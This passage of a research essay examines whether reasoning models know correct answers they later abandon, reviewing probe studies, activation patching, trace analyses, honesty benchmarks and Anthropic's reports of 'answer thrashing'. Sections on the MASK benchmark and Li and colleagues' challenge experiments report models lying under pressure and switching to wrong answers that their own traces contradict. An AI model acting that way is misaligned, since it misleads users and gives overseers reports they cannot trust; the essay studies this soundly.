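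These results don't measure whether the model knew the answer it dropped, because v affects how readily the model stops, whatever answer it has reached. Adding v also made the models somewhat more likely to keep wrong answers. On problems where a model had reached the correct answer in at least one run, 16–17% of normal continuations from a wrong stated answer recovered the correct one, compared with 11–15% when v was added.

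The same experiment includes a comparison of correct and wrong answers, which the continuations by Zhou and colleagues lacked. Without steering, the models kept a correct stated answer in 88–93% of continuations, on problems they also sometimes got wrong. They kept a wrong stated answer in 72–80%. So they seem to have held correct answers more firmly, but the difference is only suggestive because the correct and wrong answers came partly from different problems, were not matched for confidence, and included final answers as well as earlier ones.

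### Can a probe tell a correct answer from a wrong one?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to recognise correct answers partway through a trace. They used six open reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. The probes learned to predict that mark from the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the part. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, was often enough.

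The probes' AUROC is the chance that they score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For the largest of the distilled Qwen models, it was above 0.9 on AIME. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems mostly worked on another but scored only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic, which is some evidence against a single, general signal for correctness.

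Pooling answers from different problems is a more serious limitation. A probe can reach a high AUROC by recognising hard problems, without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose half the answers come from easy problems, where 90% are correct, and half from hard ones, where 10% are correct. A probe that detects only difficulty gives all answers to easy problems the same high score and all answers to hard problems the same low score. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, the probability that the correct one comes from an easy problem and the wrong one from a hard problem is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In another 18% of pairs the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the probe cannot distinguish between two answers to the same problem, such as 120 and 96.

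Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to decide when to stop, which bears more directly on abandoned answers. They ended each MATH trace at the first answer that the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy didn't change. If the probe had been good at spotting correct answers that the model was about to abandon, stopping there should have raised accuracy. But there was little room for improvement, because models abandon few correct answers on problems like these, and each early stop also risks keeping a wrong answer that the model would have corrected.

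Later work supports the basic finding but makes it look less impressive. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on activations to predict whether a whole trace would end correctly, using harder mathematics problems and newer models. Its AUROC was 0.81. Most of what the probe picked up was also available in the text, since a classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77–0.78. The gain from activations was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance would count as real.

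*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a probe on a model's activations could predict which attempts at artificial logic questions would end in a right answer. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of each attempt, before the model had stated any answer. Across questions, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a further set of questions, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations. To control for question difficulty, Kirin also compared pairs of attempts at the same question, one that ended right and one that ended wrong. The probe scored the right one higher in 74% of the 73 pairs.

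Difficulty can't explain that 74%, so some information about correctness varies from attempt to attempt. However, the 74% is a single result on one small model, and the same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the information was available in the text. The pairs came from separate attempts, which were labeled by their final answers. Testing abandoned answers would require pairs from within one trace.

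### Readable information and used information

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". The first half follows from their probes, allowing for the problem of difficulty. Their evidence for the second half is that the models keep going after the probe has reached high confidence. But the probe learned which activation patterns go with correct answers by training on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, which the model didn't have. The model may contain those patterns without any later step in its computation using them to determine when to stop. For instance, if long, tangled expressions lead to errors, a probe can learn to detect them, but that doesn't show that the model uses them as a sign of error.

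Information counts as latent knowledge only if the model can use it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the model's choice between correct and wrong answers changes too. Kirin tried several ways to improve the model's answers with the probe's signal, including pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with correctness, but none worked. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reached a similar result by interrupting models with questions about their own reasoning. The activations partly revealed whether the model was right, but the interruptions did not reliably move it towards the correct answer. Interrupting the model where it was uncertain could even make it second-guess correct work.

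The steering by Cheng and colleagues shows that the model's behaviour responds to v, but v tracks reported confidence and has no built-in connection to being right. In related work without an intervention, Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost only in traces where their probe's prediction of the final answer shifted a great deal. The "wait" in such a trace therefore probably reflects some real change of mind. It was less clear whether backtracking and the shifts happen at the same moment, and a real change of mind can still be from one guess to another.

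### Does the solution hide in the activations?

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) make the boldest claim that failing traces contain the answer, in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K. Both are ordinary language models that can work step by step when asked. For each problem, they had the model write out its working, then asked the same question again with an instruction to give only the final number. In this second run they used activation patching, replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt with the activation of one token from the earlier working, at the same layer, and then letting the model continue.

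Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with working and 8.7% without. With patching, it reached the correct answer at least once on 99.5% of problems, including 205 of the 211 it had got wrong with working.

The 99.5% "recoverability" counts every problem where at least one patch produced the right number. The experiment patched every token of the working at about half of the model's 32 layers, which is about 150 × 16 = 2,400 patches for a 150-token solution. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right number, 1 − 0.998²⁴⁰⁰ = 99% of problems would have at least one success. The patches are not independent, but the calculation shows that recoverability can be this high even when each patch is very unlikely to succeed.

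Their own control also supports this. On 100 problems, they took the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. The model still got the right answer 20.7% of the time. They reasonably conclude that most successes depend on what the patch contains. But 20.7% of 65,000 is about 13,500 successes from random vectors, an average of 135 per problem. These may be concentrated on easy problems. Without knowing how many problems had at least one such success, we can't say how far 99.5% is above what random vectors would achieve.

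Many of the patches also seem to have led the model to redo its working rather than supplied a solution. Patched runs were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full working, but only 10.8% of the time when they gave just a number, barely more than without a patch. Patches from the first quarter of the working succeeded most often, although the model had computed least by then. With enough room to write, the best single choice of early position and layer recovered 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% that the model solves when it shows its working. In one example, the original working put 144,000 seconds in four hours, ten times too many. The successful patch came from part of the word "jellyfish" at the first layer, which can hardly have contained the solution. The model then corrected the slip on its second attempt, writing 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000.

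The share of patches that succeed is better evidence, because it doesn't rise merely with the number of patches. If we pick one correct trace and one wrong trace at random, the correct one has the higher share 82% of the time. In wrong traces, an average of 12.6% of patches led to the right answer, and the median was 8.1%. So wrong traces contain usable material, but less of it and in fewer places, which fits a model that is partway to a solution better than one that has the solution and leaves it out. Difficulty could explain this result too, since each problem contributed only one trace and an easy problem is easier to solve both with working and with a patch. A fairer test would count how often patches from a wrong trace lead to some other tempting wrong answer.

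### Confident errors and hesitant correct answers

Even a well-made comparison of confidence can fail, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. At the end of failed traces from Qwen3-8B, the main probe of Subhnil and colleagues put the chance of a correct answer at 50% or more in 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined, and in 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout. After one bad step, the rest of the working can be orderly, so to the model it may look much like a correct solution. A model that counts the same 24 codes twice could easily be more confident in the wrong answer, 144, than it ever was in the correct one, 120.

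A model can also be confident in the correct answer because of a mistake. If it reaches 120 only by misreading "four-digit" as "five-digit", it may well be surer of 120 than of 96. The comparison would then wrongly indicate that the model knew the answer.

A model can also favour the correct answer while having little confidence in it. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The model had a 0.761 probability of answering "BMW" and a 0.012 probability of answering "Volvo". When asked to judge proposed answers as true or false, it gave 0.980 to both "Volvo Buses", which is right, and "BMW Group", which is wrong. Their probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.065. It therefore ranked both correct answers above every wrong one, but gave neither of them even a 50%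 chance of being right.

They trained this probe mostly on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, which pushes it to separate rival answers and not just easy questions from hard ones. They also note that a probe can succeed at judging single answers by detecting uncertainty, and that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Ranking the answers is therefore a better test than using a fixed cutoff. If a model gives 120 a probability of 0.3 and fourteen other numbers 0.05 each, a cutoff of 0.9 would class 120 as a guess, even though the model rates it six times as likely as any other answer.

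## Did the working support the answer, or only pass through it?

A count of hits includes every trace that contains 120, whether the model derived it from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 or only listed it beside 96 and 144. But only the derivation gives the model a reason to prefer 120 to 96.

A model can also gain support for an answer after writing it down, by checking it. It might guess 120 and then confirm the guess by counting 24 codes for each of the five possible first digits. A chance hit can become knowledge this way, just as someone who finds their lost keys by opening a drawer at random then knows where they are.

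*AbductionBench* separately measures the share of reasoning steps in which the correct answer is "in play", which includes merely raising it, and the share that explicitly prove or disprove any candidate. In traces from three models, more than half of the steps on average did not prove or disprove any candidate, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

One of its examples is a mystery story in which Uncle Ezra stole a book. In a failing trace, GPT-5.6-Luna names a character called Rusty as the thief in the first sentence, and later mentions Ezra only to say that an earlier trick of his doesn't explain this theft. A search of the trace for the gold answer would find Ezra's name, although the model never gave a reason to think he was the thief.

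### How easy is the answer to check?

In the 24 Game, the player has to make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. There are 4! × 4³ × 5 = 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets, though many are equivalent. Given 4, 6, 10 and 11, a model might find (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) by trial and error. It can then confirm the answer without an answer key by calculating the result and checking that each number appears once.

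The codes problem is harder to check, because there is nothing to substitute 120 into. The model has to count again, preferably by a different method. On a graduate-level science question with four options, there may be no way to check, so the rest of the trace may never confirm a correct guess. If the model guesses B correctly and later moves to C, it abandons a correct answer that it never knew was correct.

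An abandoned correct answer is more surprising in the 24 Game than on a hard multiple-choice question, as long as the model checked it.

### Complete solutions in failing traces

*ARBOR* looks for complete correct solutions in three tasks where a program can recognise them: the 24 Game, ZebraLogic and PlanBench. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. PlanBench problems require a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks one at a time into a given stack, and any sequence that works is correct. The main results come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B.

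The method turns each trace into a tree. A language model labels every step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result or ruling something out. An ordinary program then replays these operations in order. If the reasoning model supposes that Bob lives in house 5, the program opens a branch, and it closes the branch if the model rejects that idea. Each point in the tree records everything the model has established up to then, such as the puzzle cells filled in so far or the numbers not yet used. The program can then test whether the solution at that point is complete and correct and, if it is unfinished, whether a correct solution can still be reached from there.

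Searching for a complete puzzle grid is a much stricter test than searching for a number. A logic puzzle with five houses and five attributes has (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion, possible grids, so blind guessing would almost never produce the right one.

| Task | Failing traces that held a complete correct solution | Of these, ended on a wrong answer | Of these, ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 17.3% | 13.4% | 67.2% |
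| 24 Game | 30.8% | 54.3% | 34.1% |
| PlanBench | 14.8% | 77.2% | 0.7% |

The remaining traces either ended without an answer or settled on the correct solution in their reasoning and still failed. A trace that runs out of tokens has no final answer, so it doesn't contain an abandoned correct answer in our sense. Multiplying the first two columns shows that about 2% of failing traces on ZebraLogic, 17% on the 24 Game and 11% on PlanBench contained a correct solution but ended on a wrong answer.

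Even in those traces, the model may not have detected that it had a solution. The program combines cells that the model filled in over many steps, so the tree can contain a complete grid that the model never wrote out in one place.

Leaving a correct solution is also common in traces that succeed. *ARBOR* records a "post-answer attempt" when the model has a complete correct solution and starts to search elsewhere or check again. This happened in 57% of all traces on the 24 Game. Across the three tasks, the odds of ending wrong were 0.08 times as high for traces with such an attempt as for traces of the same length on the same task without one. For instance, if half of the traces without an attempt ended wrong, about 7% of those with one would.

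That odds ratio doesn't mean that leaving a solution is harmless, because a model has to find a correct solution before it can leave one, and many traces in the comparison group never found any. Comparing traces on the same problem gives a ratio of 0.14, but the same difficulty remains. How often the model gets back to the right answer is more informative. For the 24 Game, the published figures imply that about 93% of traces with another attempt after the answer ended correct. Such attempts are common, and they don't seem to become rarer in larger models, since their rate showed no clear change between models of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

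### Had the model checked the solution before leaving it?

*ARBOR* does not report how often the model had verified a correct solution before moving on, which is the figure we most want. Two other results are relevant to this question.

In the 24 Game, attempts made after the model had already found an answer tended to follow a stretch with no checks. A rule that flagged steps after such a stretch caught 42% of these attempts. Of the steps it flagged, 30% were such attempts, compared with about 17% of steps picked at random from the same set, so the tendency is real but weak. In one example, the model finds (4 × 6) × (11 − 10), writes that the expression is valid, and a few steps later tries 11 + 10.

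When the model had a correct solution, it wrongly assessed that solution as a failure in under 1% of cases. So faulty checks seldom caused it to abandon a correct solution. More often, it seems, it kept looking without identifying any particular problem with the solution it had.

A passed check is good evidence only if a wrong answer would have failed it. When Qwen3-8B checked a step that its earlier results did not permit, it still passed the step 49% of the time on PlanBench, 57% in the 24 Game and 89% on ZebraLogic. If correct solutions passed 99% of the time and wrong ones 89%, a pass would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 0.99/0.89, or about 1.1. Checks on complete solutions may be stricter than checks on single steps, but they also miss many errors. In the 24 Game, the model committed 915 times to an answer that the rules or its own results contradicted, and 67%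 of those answers had already passed a check.

A model's check can miss an error even in simple arithmetic. Given 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model computes 6 ÷ (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. When it checks its work, it notices that the 4 is left over but not that it has reused the 8. A check can turn a chance hit into knowledge only if it covers whatever could be wrong.

### Models that do not accept a correct solution

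If having a correct answer in its text were enough for a model to know it, the model should be able to use one that a researcher puts there. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, using AIME 2024 problems and three open models of 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters, all well behind current ones. They split each trace at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each part, they inserted a full correct solution, with reasoning and answer, worded as if the model had just thought of it, and let the model continue.

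After the solution was inserted, the models often wrote thousands more tokens and frequently doubted or discarded it. There were only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in the trace onwards. On one problem, a model accepted the correct answer nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion, but its words, "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct", read more like giving up than recognising a proof.

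Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues mainly measure how much the models wrote after the insertion, and they give no overall rate of rejection. A long continuation may just be a careful check, and many ended on the correct answer. The researchers also did not insert wrong solutions for comparison. If a model resists every solution that doesn't follow from its own earlier working, its resistance will look like a fault when the solution is correct, but like good judgement when the solution is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, the model recovered from nearly all of the false corrections they inserted.

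The experiment does show that a trace can contain a complete, correct solution that the model doesn't treat as correct. The same must be possible for a bare number that the model wrote in passing. Someone with the answer key can see that 120 is right, but the model has to work that out, and failing to do so is different from failing to report an answer it knew.

### Correct solutions that come with support

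*TuringSpace* is closer to the case we want, because the models worked out and supported the correct solutions themselves. The analysis covers all 293 failed attempts by three open models on one set of 125 spatial puzzles.

In most of these attempts, the model formed a wrong belief within its first two steps. It questioned that belief in 89% of attempts, but usually got no further than doubt or an untested alternative. It reasoned out the correct solution in 58 attempts, or 20%. In 36 of those 58, it went back to its original wrong belief. It switched to the correct belief in 19 attempts, nearly always after the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

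In one example, a model has to predict where a falling block will land. It computes the right cell and states it as its conclusion, but then submits the cell it had chosen at the start because it is unsure how far the block falls. The computation supports the correct answer, so it is hard to call that answer a chance hit. But the computation depends on how far the block falls, so the model's doubt about the distance also applies to the result. The model had better grounds for the correct cell than a guess would give, but it did not know that the cell was correct.

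The model's reasons for going back to its wrong belief were often much worse. In 86% of the 36 attempts, it reported a detail that the screenshot did not show, compared with 55% of attempts in which it never questioned its belief. In 89%, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work, compared with 16%. The wrong belief therefore had written support too, though much of it was false. A reader who looks only for evidence for the correct answer will miss how strong the case for the wrong one seemed in the same trace.

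These figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't show that a model usually rejects a correct solution it has reasoned out. The three models made 375 attempts on these puzzles and succeeded in 82, which include any attempts where a model corrected itself in time. If 40 of those 82 also began with a wrong belief, and the model then worked out the correct solution and adopted it, the models would have gone back to their wrong belief in only 36 of 98 cases, or 37%. Finding the real rate would require labeling the successful attempts by the same rules.

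### Counting only answers with valid working

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that distinguishes chance hits from answers supported by the reasoning. They were responding to the finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that a model without reinforcement learning catches up with its trained version on pass@k once k, the number of attempts, is large enough. This suggested that training adds no new ability. But that paper also acknowledges that with many attempts a model can reach the right answer by accident, through incorrect reasoning.

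Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is accurate and complete. Suppose that c of n attempts have the correct answer, and d of those c also have valid reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning), replaces c with d in the usual estimate:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n−d, K) / C(n, K).

With two correct answers in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@3 was 0.53. If only one of the two has valid reasoning, CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30.

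Checking this many long solutions by hand was impractical, so they had a small reasoning model judge each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the untrained model caught up on pass@k as before, but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024 attempts, because its reasoning was often flawed when its answer was right. The two models differed much less on easier benchmarks such as MATH-500. Late in their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

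How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning lands on the right answer. Let v be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning leads to the correct answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does. The share of correct answers that have valid reasoning behind them is then

vα / (vα + (1 − v)β).

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use valid reasoning, and valid reasoning gives the correct answer 90% of the time. On a four-option question, invalid reasoning might be right 25% of the time, so only 29% of the correct answers would have valid reasoning. On a problem with a whole-number answer, such as an AIME problem, invalid reasoning might be right 1% of the time, and the share would be 91%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a correct answer to an AIME problem is better evidence of valid reasoning than a correct answer to a multiple-choice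 question.

The same rule would suit abandoned correct answers. A researcher would count a failing trace only if the model gave valid working for the gold answer, or a valid check of it, before dropping it. In the codes problem, a trace that reached 120 through 5 × 4 × 3 × 2, with a reason for each factor, would count. The researcher would exclude a trace that just tried 24 × 4, 24 × 5 and 24 × 6, or one that reached 120 by misreading "four-digit" as "five-digit". Repeated attempts would not reveal that misreading, because a model that made it every time would be right every time. It would pass even a strict threshold on Cover@τ, the measure from *Beyond Pass@k* that requires a set share of attempts to be correct.

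The judge should also assess the working for 96 and 144, without seeing the gold answer. Valid working can't lead to a wrong answer, so every time the judge approves the working for 96 or 144, it is mistaken. How often this happens gives an error rate for the judge on the same traces. If the judge approved the working behind 20% of correct candidates and 15% of wrong ones, that would be weak evidence that the correct ones had real support.

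Even with a good judge, this rule would miss some knowledge, because models skip steps and a correct answer without full working may still come from knowledge. The count is best read as the number of cases with positive evidence of support, and the other cases are undecided.

### Does the written working produce the answer?

All of this assumes that the written working contributes to the answer. A model might settle on an answer internally and then write a justification, or write flawed working while some other internal process finds the right answer. *AbductionBench* treats traces as outputs that a reader can examine, not as faithful records of internal computation. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues go further and doubt that written reasoning meaningfully supports the models' problem-solving.

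The order of the text is a poor guide to whether the working supported the answer. *AbductionBench* prints two traces in which GPT-5.6-Luna solves the same mystery about a stolen baseball souvenir. One names the culprit at once and then lists the evidence, while the other lists much the same evidence and names the culprit at the end. The model may have settled on the culprit equally early in both, even though the second trace looks more like a derivation.

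Still, the models that Ballon and colleagues tested did much better with their own trace than with one from another question. So the content of the trace affects how well they answer, but we can't tell from this whether a particular line produced a particular answer.

The working also does not need to have caused the answer for the model to know it. We said that a model knows 120 if, among other things, it can support 120 with working. A model that thinks of 120 first and then writes a valid derivation has shown that it can, just as a student who guesses a theorem and then proves it knows that the theorem is true. The objection is stronger when a justification is easy to invent. On many multiple-choice questions, a model can write a plausible paragraph for any option, and the models in *TuringSpace* invented details to defend wrong beliefs. It is much harder to produce a valid solution to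 a hard mathematics problem without being able to solve it.

A researcher can test whether the model relied on its working by changing a step. Suppose the trace says 5 × 4 × 3 × 2, and the researcher changes the last factor to 1 before letting the model continue. If the model then answers 60, its answer depended on that line. If it still answers 120, either it corrected the change or it got the answer from another source. A continuation that mentions the altered factor would suggest a correction. If the model reaches 120 without comment, it probably had another source, and the written derivation would tell us little about why it later abandoned 120.

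## Which charges of dishonesty survive?

We use "lying" to mean asserting something that one believes to be false at the time. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 120, then checks its working, finds what looks like a mistake and answers 144. A model that sincerely changes its mind in this way gives a wrong answer but does not lie, whatever it believed earlier in the trace.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition also requires the speaker to intend the other person to believe the statement. Many philosophers reject that condition because, for example, a witness who gives false testimony out of fear may be lying without intending anyone to believe it. Intentions are even harder to establish in a language model than beliefs, so we leave this condition out. This makes lying easier to prove,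 so a charge that fails here would also fail under the stricter definition.

A true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find him in the cemetery. On the usual definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Similarly, a model that believed the answer was 144 but gave 120 to please a user would be lying, even though 120 is correct. Researchers who look only at wrong final answers would miss such lies.

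A model can also lie when the belief it contradicts is true only by luck. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 120, only by misreading the question, still believes it at the end, and answers 144. It lies because it asserts something it believes to be false, even though it never knew that the answer was 120. Some philosophers hold that people lie only if they know that what they say is false, and on that account the model would not be lying. Marsili, in *Lying*, rejects that account and offers a series of counterexamples.

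### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and honest if its assertion matches its belief. A model that first finds the correct answer, 120, but then comes to believe the answer is 144 and says so is therefore honest but inaccurate.

To find out what a model believes, they ask it about a fact three times in neutral settings, with two further indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. They also give it a task that creates a reason to say something false. They count a lie only if the model clearly asserts something that contradicts its neutral answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief, and if it dodges the issue under pressure, they record it as evasive.

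The study covered 30 models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it lies.

The method needs a change before we can apply it to reasoning traces. Ren and colleagues measure the belief in a separate conversation, which works only if the belief is the same in both conversations, so they avoid tasks in which the model is told there is new evidence. But a long trace contains many new calculations and checks, any of which might change what the model believes. We can't infer from a fresh run that gives 120 what the model believed when it wrote 144. The researcher has to copy the trace up to that point and ask the neutral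 question there.

### Knowing at step 40 and not at step 90

A model can also stop knowing something without forgetting anything. In 1973 the philosopher Gilbert Harman explained that new evidence can change what you know. Suppose you know that your car is in the parking lot, and then a friend reports seeing a car just like yours being towed. Even if your car hasn't moved, you may no longer know that it is in the lot, or that the report is misleading. It would therefore be dogmatic to ignore the report on the grounds that you knew where your car was, so any evidence to the contrary must be misleading.

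The same can happen within a trace. Suppose that at step 40 the model has counted the codes correctly and is 95% confident in 120. It then counts again by another method, includes the same 24 codes twice and gets 144. If a recount disagrees with a correct answer 2% of the time and with a wrong answer 80% of the time, the odds on 120 fall from 19 to 1 to

19 × 0.02/0.80 = 0.475 to 1,

or a probability of about 32%. The recount was wrong, but the model has not noticed that. By step 90 it no longer knows that the answer is 120, and if it answers 144, it makes an honest mistake.

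A model that ignored every sign against its first answer would have kept the correct count here, but it would also keep its wrong first answers. Dropping 120 after a bare "wait", without finding any fault, is harder to justify. Even so, if the model no longer believes 120, dropping it is careless rather than dishonest.

### The final answer contradicts the trace

The strongest charge is that the trace still supports 120 at its end, but the model answers 144. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) calls this an "unfaithful conclusion" and gives the example of a model that correctly derives x = 5 and then concludes x = 7.

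Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for such contradictions by challenging a model's answer to each question eight times in a row, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some challenges were as mild as "Are you sure?", some appealed to the majority or to an expert, and two suggested a particular wrong answer. They used 700 questions each from a four-option general knowledge set, MMLU-Pro, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

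After each reply, a judge model read the trace and named the answer it ended on. The judge saw neither the question nor the gold answer, which removes the hindsight problem. For each question that the tested model first answered correctly, Li and colleagues found the first challenge at which it switched to a wrong answer and checked whether its trace still ended on the correct one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, which can run with its reasoning on or off. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

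| Questions | Reasoning | First switches to a wrong answer | Trace still ended on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (51%) |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) |
| GSM8K | On | 25 | 8 (32%) |

In one case, the question was where in the throat tonsil tissue commonly lies. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and ended on C, which was correct. It then answered D.

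Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. With reasoning on, contradictions between the two did rise, from 23 to 34 on general knowledge and from 12 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. But switches in which the trace also changed fell much more, from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. These counts suggest that contradictions became a larger percentage of switches mainly because reasoning prevented most of the other switches.

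There is less evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate trace, switched only 17 times on MMLU-Pro and contradicted its trace in nine of those switches (about 53%). Gemma-4-31B had its built-in reasoning turned off and wrote its working in the reply itself. It contradicted that working in four of 21 switches on general knowledge (19%) and two of nine on MMLU-Pro (22%).

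### How good is the evidence for these contradictions?

To check whether the judge had misread the traces, Li and colleagues gave 100 of the contradictory ones to GPT-4o. It identified the same answer as the judge in 86 cases, a different answer in one and no clear conclusion in 13. When both the trace and the answer were correct, GPT-4o always found a clear conclusion. The contradictory traces therefore seem somewhat less conclusive. Li and colleagues describe a "partial decoupling" rather than a model that plainly knows and lies.

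Li and colleagues cut each trace to 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, and GPT-4o read the same text as the first judge. If they kept the beginning, both judges would have missed any change of answer near the end of a longer trace, which is the part that matters most for this charge. GPT-4o could not have corrected that error.

Another test partly addresses that worry. Li and colleagues measured the probability of each option after the trace, just before the model would name its answer. In 84% of 80 contradictory cases, the correct option was the most likely, and its average probability was 0.82. So the model usually still favoured the correct answer when the trace ended, even though its full reply gave a wrong one.

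In other contradictions, the trace has a wrong answer and the reply has a correct one. The same test included 197 of these, though that number may not reflect how common they are. A failed attempt to fix mismatches suggests that they are common. Whenever trace and answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of those answers and made 56% wrong. That 56% had been right before the rewrite, so in most of these disagreements the trace apparently ended on a wrong option. Li and colleagues blame the rewriting itself, because a trace written under pressure also mentions the user's wrong option. That could explain a bad rewrite, but not why a correct answer disagreed with the trace before the rewrite.

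If contradicting its trace were enough to make a model's answer a lie, a model that ended its trace on D and answered C would be lying too, even if C was correct. Many of these mismatches, whether the final answer is right or wrong, seem more likely to come from a weak connection between the trace and the answer.

### Does the trace report what the model believes?

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that connection in six open models. In one experiment, they inserted a misleading step into the trace, such as a restatement of the options with the letters shifted. A consistent model would either point out the error and keep its conclusion, or follow the step and change its conclusion to match. On GPQA Diamond, the models did one or the other in only 46–58% of cases on average. Some written steps therefore have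 little effect on the conclusion, or a different effect from the one a reader would expect.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the trace and compared the answer the model gave immediately with the one it gave after writing an explanation. In the explanation, which comes after the trace, the models often added new reasoning and departed from the trace's conclusion. Xiong and colleagues note that this sometimes helps, because a trace that ends on a wrong conclusion may contain a correct one earlier.

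This could explain part of what Li and colleagues found. When the model was forced to answer right after the trace, it was usually correct, and the wrong answer came only in the full reply. If the reply contains a new argument for D, that argument, even a bad one, may have persuaded the model. In the tonsil example, the reply states D without arguing for it, so a late change of mind is harder to believe, though a slip is still possible.

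To support the charge, a researcher would ask the model again, right after its final answer and without pressure, which option is correct. If it chooses C, it probably never believed D. If it chooses D, it may have changed its mind, or it may just be repeating its last answer, as models often do. The later rounds of Li and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because each adds another challenge.

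### Answer thrashing

The clearest published case of a model writing an answer that its own reasoning rejects comes from training. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model alternates between two answers in apparent distress.

In the card's main example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly works out 24 several times but keeps writing 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and at one point suggests that a demon has possessed it. In the final response, it derives 24 once more and then gives the area as 48.

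Anthropic often saw this on problems where the recorded answer used in training was wrong. In this case the correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. When researchers traced the internal causes of the "48", they found a feature for saying 48 that was active while the model was still reading the problem. They concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its reasoning. They did not see such distress in ordinary use during pilot tests, and do not expect it to arise often outside training.

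The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, revises this explanation. Wrongly recorded answers were not always the cause, since the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code. Memorised sequences in general may be responsible. Anthropic found thrashing in about 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the correct output, but sometimes gave up and returned an empty one.

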